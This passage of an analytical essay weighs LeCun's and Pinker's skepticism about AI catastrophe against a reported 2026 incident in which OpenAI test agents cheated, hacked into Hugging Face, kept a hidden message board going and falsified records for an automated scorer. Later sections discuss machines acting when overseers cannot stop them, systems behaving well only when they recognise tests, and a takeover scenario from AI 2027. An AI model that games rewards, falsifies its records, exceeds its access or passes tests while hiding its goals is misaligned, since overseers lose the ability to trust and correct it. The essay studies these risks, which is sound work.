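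The remark is most accurate if "asked" means "rewarded". OpenAI found that cheating and probing for forbidden tools had earned rewards in training and had become more common as training went on. In that sense, the agents did what they were trained to do. But this is what Russell warned about. He argued that machines would pursue the objective they were given by means their makers did not foresee, because the makers had left something out. A system that breaks into another company while doing what it was rewarded for is an example of this problem.

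The incident does support LeCun in other respects. Nothing about it suggests that the agents had an instinct to dominate, and better safeguards might well have prevented it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products could cut the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. A second model, which checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI already had these safeguards, which are roughly the kind LeCun has in mind, but did not use them in the test. Still, a 99% reduction among 700 agents would leave seven, and one agent was enough to start the message board on which the others organised.

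Correction also worked, but slowly. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board. The people who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know what the board meant. Their repairs happened to wipe it, but the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. OpenAI detected the wider activity on 19 July, began shutting down the test runs, and later quarantined the main model involved. Under LeCun's rule, people must change an objective whenever bad effects emerge, but they have to see those effects first. Here, some agents were learning to falsify the records people would rely on. About 7% of the records investigators examined contained false entries, although the ones they found were small, obvious trials meant for the automated scorer.

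Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, drew a much darker conclusion than LeCun. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This is her personal judgment about a trend, and she acknowledges that the agents made little effort to hide from people. For correction to fail, future agents would have to direct the same effort at human investigators instead of an automated scorer.

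LeCun's explanation also undermines his 2019 claim that people clever enough to build superintelligent machines would include safeguards. He now says that a leading AI company designed its safeguards horribly, and that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, the people who set the goals are less careful than his optimism requires. He can still argue that the companies will learn from their accidents, as aircraft makers did. OpenAI has tightened its controls since July, but its next models will also be better at finding the remaining gaps.

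## Whether pursuing one goal blindly counts as intelligent

LeCun trusts people to notice a machine's bad goal and correct it. Pinker thinks a machine that pursued one goal and ignored everything else would be stupid, so a really intelligent machine would not behave that way. If he is right, people would have much less to correct.

His main target is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) describes it as a stationery company's AI that turns all the matter it can get, including every living thing, into paperclips and the means of making them.

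### Why Pinker calls the paperclip maximiser stupid

In his 2019 essay on tech prophecy, Pinker mentions other stories of this kind. In one, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In others, an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip, or fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces because it learned about happiness from photographs.

He considers these stories self-refuting because they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. He argues that engineers could not forget to install the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, because that ability "is intelligence". He says the same about working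 out what a speaker means in context.

In a blunter version quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker says that a system that "monomaniacally" made paperclips, oblivious to goals such as not turning human beings into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid".

Pinker has also made a different argument about the same machine. In a reply to critics, published in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he grants that a system designed only to make paperclips "might wreak havoc", but says this is why nobody would build one. He argues that engineers never design complex technology to do one thing regardless of the consequences, and notes that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard. This argument is about engineers, and it fits his claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence.

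The argument that a machine blindly pursuing one goal would be "artificially stupid" is hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. If intelligence does not determine a machine's goals, a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal, and that goal would not make it stupid.

### Balancing, understanding and adopting goals

Whether Pinker can hold both views depends on what he thinks an intelligent machine does with goals. He could mean any of these:

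- **Balancing.** An intelligent agent balances the goals it already has.
- **Understanding.** It understands the goals that people have, including what they mean by an instruction.
- **Adopting.** It takes on people's goals as its own.

Suppose a machine that runs a dam has two goals, a steady water level and low repair bills, and scores every plan in points.

| Plan | Points for a steady level | Points lost to repairs | Machine's score | The town |
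|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gates and run every pump at full power | 12 | 6 | 6 | Flooded |
| Open the gates | 10 | 1 | 9 | Flooded |
| Release the water slowly | 7 | 2 | 5 | Dry |

The machine balances its goals well. It gives up the steadiest water level because the pumps would cost too much to repair, and it opens the gates. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, it has more than one goal, but it still floods the town because protecting the town is not one of them.

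Now suppose the machine also understands people. It knows that its operators wanted a steady water level without drowning anybody, and it can predict how horrified they will be. This knowledge doesn't change the scores in the table, but it might change the machine's behaviour if the operators could stop it in time. The machine might release the water slowly to avoid trouble, or it might open the gates at night, when the operators are less likely to stop it.

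The machine reliably saves the town only if it adopts the operators' goals. If it deducts more than 4 points for a flood, the slow release becomes its best plan. That deduction changes the machine's goal, and neither better arithmetic nor a better grasp of English would produce it.

Being able to balance goals and understand what people want is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. An agent with almost any set of final goals can be good at trading them off, and knowing what people want helps both a charity and a con artist. If Pinker means only these abilities, he can consistently say that goals are extraneous to intelligence, but then he has no grounds for saying that an intelligent machine would spare us.

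If he means that intelligence includes adopting human goals, he gets the reassurance, but he has to deny the orthogonality thesis and give up his own claim that goals are extraneous. The ArtsJournal passage suggests he sometimes slides into this view. His example of a goal that the stupid machine overlooks is to avoid turning human beings into paperclips. That is a human goal, and the machine would be bad at balancing its goals only if it shared this one. Yet in the next sentence he calls it a fallacy to think that intelligence implies a will to power. If intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, he needs to explain why it would bring a desire to spare humans.

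A skeptic could define intelligence more broadly, so that nothing counts as intelligent unless it cares about people. Many readers would sympathise, since people often treat good judgment as part of intelligence. Captain Ahab, in Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*, partly recognises that his means are sane but his motive and object are mad, and one might well hesitate to call him intelligent. His pursuit of the whale still led to his crew's deaths. Similarly, a machine that doesn't count as intelligent under the broader definition may still be extremely good at achieving its goal.

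Yoshua Bengio uses the narrower sense of intelligence. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says that intelligence can serve "goals that are not ethical", whether those goals are a person's or the AI's own. This is his opinion rather than an experimental result, but it is easy to find people who understand others perfectly well and exploit them.

### Keeping to the letter of a contract

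Suppose a couple hires a caterer to provide "a hot lunch for 200 guests" at their wedding. He knows what they mean, but he notices that the contract doesn't define lunch, so he serves 200 cups of soup and keeps the money he saves.

To exploit the contract's wording, this caterer had to know what the couple wanted, see where the contract fell short of it, and predict that they would object too late. A caterer who sincerely thought they wanted soup would have been much easier to deal with, because a phone call would have corrected him. Pinker's argument about elementary blunders applies only to the sincere caterer.

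Pinker could reply that cheating customers is stupid because it ruins a caterer's reputation. That is often true, but it is a point about balancing goals, and it depends on the caterer wanting more customers. If he is retiring the next day, the soup may serve his goals very well.

The OpenAI agent that changed a machine's clock to get the right time stamp also followed the literal wording of its task. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the agent knew that nobody would approve.

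The agents that broke into Hugging Face are better evidence of understanding, because they recognised that the attack was out of bounds. They broke the wording of their instructions as well as the intent, whereas the caterer broke only the intent. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* describes them as having "tried to cheat on a test", a fair description that implies some grasp of what the test was for.

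Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental catastrophe predictions, finds little evidence that the AI agents it discusses were "acting of their own volition", but it still reports that they violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. A system can cover up cheating effectively only if it can tell what the people or programs checking its work would count as cheating. Whether or not this amounts to understanding in the full human sense, the agents could distinguish what their makers wanted from what would pass the checks, and they pursued what would pass.

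The agents went on attacking after they had found a passing answer, which looks like poor balancing even by the standard of their own goals. Pinker could reasonably call that stupid, but the label would not have protected Hugging Face.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

The dispute became more personal in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He praised Alexander warmly, denied having called him names, and stood by his view that most of the catastrophe scenarios are "preposterous", including the paperclip maximiser.

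In the letter, Pinker also conceded that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to a summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the AI race came from the community that had warned about the risks. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control.

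Pinker's concession about companies weakens his 2019 argument more than his concession about language models does. He had called the catastrophe stories self-refuting partly because nobody clever enough to build such an AI would be foolish enough to hand over control without testing it. If companies are more reckless than he expected, that combination of cleverness and foolishness is less absurd than it seemed. Pinker can still say that being reckless is very different from giving an untested machine control of the universe. But how far a company would go depends on competition and regulation, so he can't settle it by pointing to a contradiction in the story.

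Alexander replies to four arguments from the letter in turn. The first is Pinker's claim that intelligence is a collection of separate skills and not a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to machines. Pinker says this claim was the focus of his exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) recorded the second round of that exchange that July. The claim came up again in Pinker's emails with the writer Richard Hanania, who suggested that arguments over IQ had led people to imagine intelligence as something real that lies on one scale for every species and for machines.

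Alexander thinks a single scale of intelligence is good enough for his argument. He points out that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and says his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He mocks Pinker's objection by citing a joke paper which argues that machines can never be larger than humans because things can be big in some ways and small in others, and observes that a cruise ship is simply bigger than a person.

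Alexander also points to Pinker's record in predicting AI progress. In 2022, early language models could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander expected larger models to get this right, as GPT-4 later did, and says Pinker guessed they would not.

This part of the dispute doesn't fully support either man's view of the paperclip maximiser. If Pinker is right that intelligence is a collection of separate skills, a machine could be superb at chemistry and hopeless at working out what people mean, just as he said the AI systems of 2019 were idiot savants. It would then be possible for a machine to be brilliant at manipulating atoms but foolish about instructions, a combination Pinker calls self-refuting.

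If Alexander is right that the skills improve together, Pinker's complaint about that combination becomes more convincing, because a machine able to transmute elements would very probably know what the stationery company meant. But Alexander's evidence concerns skills such as grammar, trivia and programming, so it gives no reason to expect that a machine which scores higher will care more about what the company wanted.

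In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the dispute in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In the scenario, an AI system behaves well until its makers believe they have solved the problem of controlling it. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then it finds people "too much of an impediment" and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

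The machine in this story understands what people want and gives them much of it for as long as that is useful, so it is not artificially stupid in Pinker's sense. To show that the story is implausible, a skeptic has to dispute something else, such as the speed of events, the ease of making the weapons, or the assumption that the machine would end up with such goals at all.

One of Pinker's complaints does address the whole chain. In a passage from the Hanania exchange that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces, he objects that people worried about AI pile one dubious assumption on another. Long chains are indeed weaker than they feel. If a story needs five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the whole story has a probability of

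0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

That is still about as high as one in three, the larger of the two extinction estimates Pinker attributes to Alexander. If each step is only 30% likely, the probability falls to about 0.2%. So the complaint is persuasive only if the individual assumptions are as doubtful as Pinker thinks, and he has to show that for each one.

### Learning to understand and to comply

Pinker's best defence is to drop the claim that intelligence includes adopting human goals and argue instead that the machines people are actually building are likely to have both.

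A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, in which the reply to a request for help usually addresses what the person meant. By learning to predict such replies, the model learns both what people want and how a cooperative person responds. Developers then train it further on conversations in which it does as people ask. On this view, the model acquires its skill and its cooperative behavior from the same examples, so developers don't have to build a capable but alien mind first and then struggle to interest it in human wishes.

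The models available so far give this some support. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the interviewer suggests to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that GPT-4 does not seem like a paperclip maximiser and "understands human values". GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad's question about curing cancer also gives it some support.

The paperclip maximiser may also reflect an earlier kind of AI. In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown reports that Sam, an AI practitioner, argues that people in the industry based their picture of AI on bad science fiction and on systems that learned by trial and error to collect a reward. Such a system resembles the paperclip maximiser because its makers specify the reward but not how to get it. These systems excelled at Go and simple video games, but Sam argues that the wider world is too big and varied for them to learn by trial and error.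 To keep the systems from doing anything unwelcome, researchers had a person choose the more appropriate of two possible actions, so that the systems learned to prefer what people approved of.

Some people who study alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the right goals, have become more hopeful. In *against doom and pause ai*, segyges quotes an essay whose author came to think within six months that solving alignment is "fairly straightforward" for current language-model agents. The author thinks ordinary research has a good chance of solving it within ten years. But segyges also quotes a warning that keeping goals stable will take constant adaptation once systems keep learning or start improving themselves.

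The defence is serious and needs no strange definition of intelligence, but it depends on training continuing to reward cooperation. Companies now also reward language models for completing tasks, which brings back some of the trial-and-error learning that Sam associates with the older systems. OpenAI's agents, which had earned rewards for cheating, had also learned from human language, so a model that has learned both to understand instructions and to follow them can later understand them without following them.

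Pinker also supports his view by pointing out that engineers develop technology step by step, testing and adjusting it as they go. He notes that in advanced societies, deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. This record is impressive, and it is reasonable to expect testing to catch many bad AI systems as well.

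But a ladder or a car engine does not know what the inspector is looking for. Suppose developers are 90% confident that a new system has adopted their goals. The remaining 10% is the chance that it understands those goals without sharing them. A system that shares them passes a certain test 99% of the time, and one that merely understands them passes 30% of the time, because it often gives itself away. After one pass, the probability that the system shares the developers' goals is

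(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 97%

Ten passes in ten independent tests would make it practically certain. Now suppose that the system that merely understands can recognise a test and behaves well during it, so that it also passes 99% of the time. The probability then stays at the original 90%, however many tests the system passes.

The figures are invented and the second case is extreme, since real systems recognise some tests and miss others. Developers can also look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as how a system works internally. Still, Pinker expects machines to avoid blunders by working out what people intend, and the same ability would let a machine pass people's tests without sharing their goals.

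### Two notions of intelligence in the case for catastrophe

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in their 2021 paper on orthogonality that the standard case for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses, a complaint similar to the one against Pinker.

One premise of that case is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. Müller and Cannon think this requires *general* intelligence, the broad ability that people have and machines would have more of. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they think is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, skill in finding means to a given goal. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow. If they are about the same kind, Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false.

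They discuss a machine that plays Go. To be dangerous in the way Bostrom describes, it must be able to consider actions outside the game, such as bribing or killing its opponent. They see no good reason why a machine that can do this could not also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go.

The argument is a problem for anyone who describes a machine as able to think about everything except its own goal. But a machine can question its goal without caring about the answer, like the cube maker that could get top marks in an ethics exam. A Go machine that asks whether winning matters most will judge by its own standards, and if winning is its only final goal, it will answer yes.

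Bostrom's side can also try to make the argument with only one notion of intelligence. Seeing that a bribe would win the game is skill in finding means, applied to the whole world instead of a board. A machine with enough of that skill across enough situations might escape human control without questioning its purpose. Müller and Cannon doubt that purely instrumental intelligence would be enough for that. This is partly an empirical question. The Hugging Face agents looked well outside their assigned task for ways to pass it, which is modest evidence that instrumental intelligence can take a machine some of the way toward escaping control.

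If Müller and Cannon are right, the best-known argument for catastrophe fails, which helps the skeptics. But that does not make a takeover unlikely, and the two philosophers accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

Pinker cannot accept the whole paper. If general intelligence includes the ability to revise one's goals, then goals are not extraneous to it, and he loses the premise he uses to answer the fear of domination. A machine that could reason its way to new goals might decide to be kind, but it might also conclude that people would be better off if it were in charge. Pinker could no longer rule that out by saying that being smart is not the same as wanting something.
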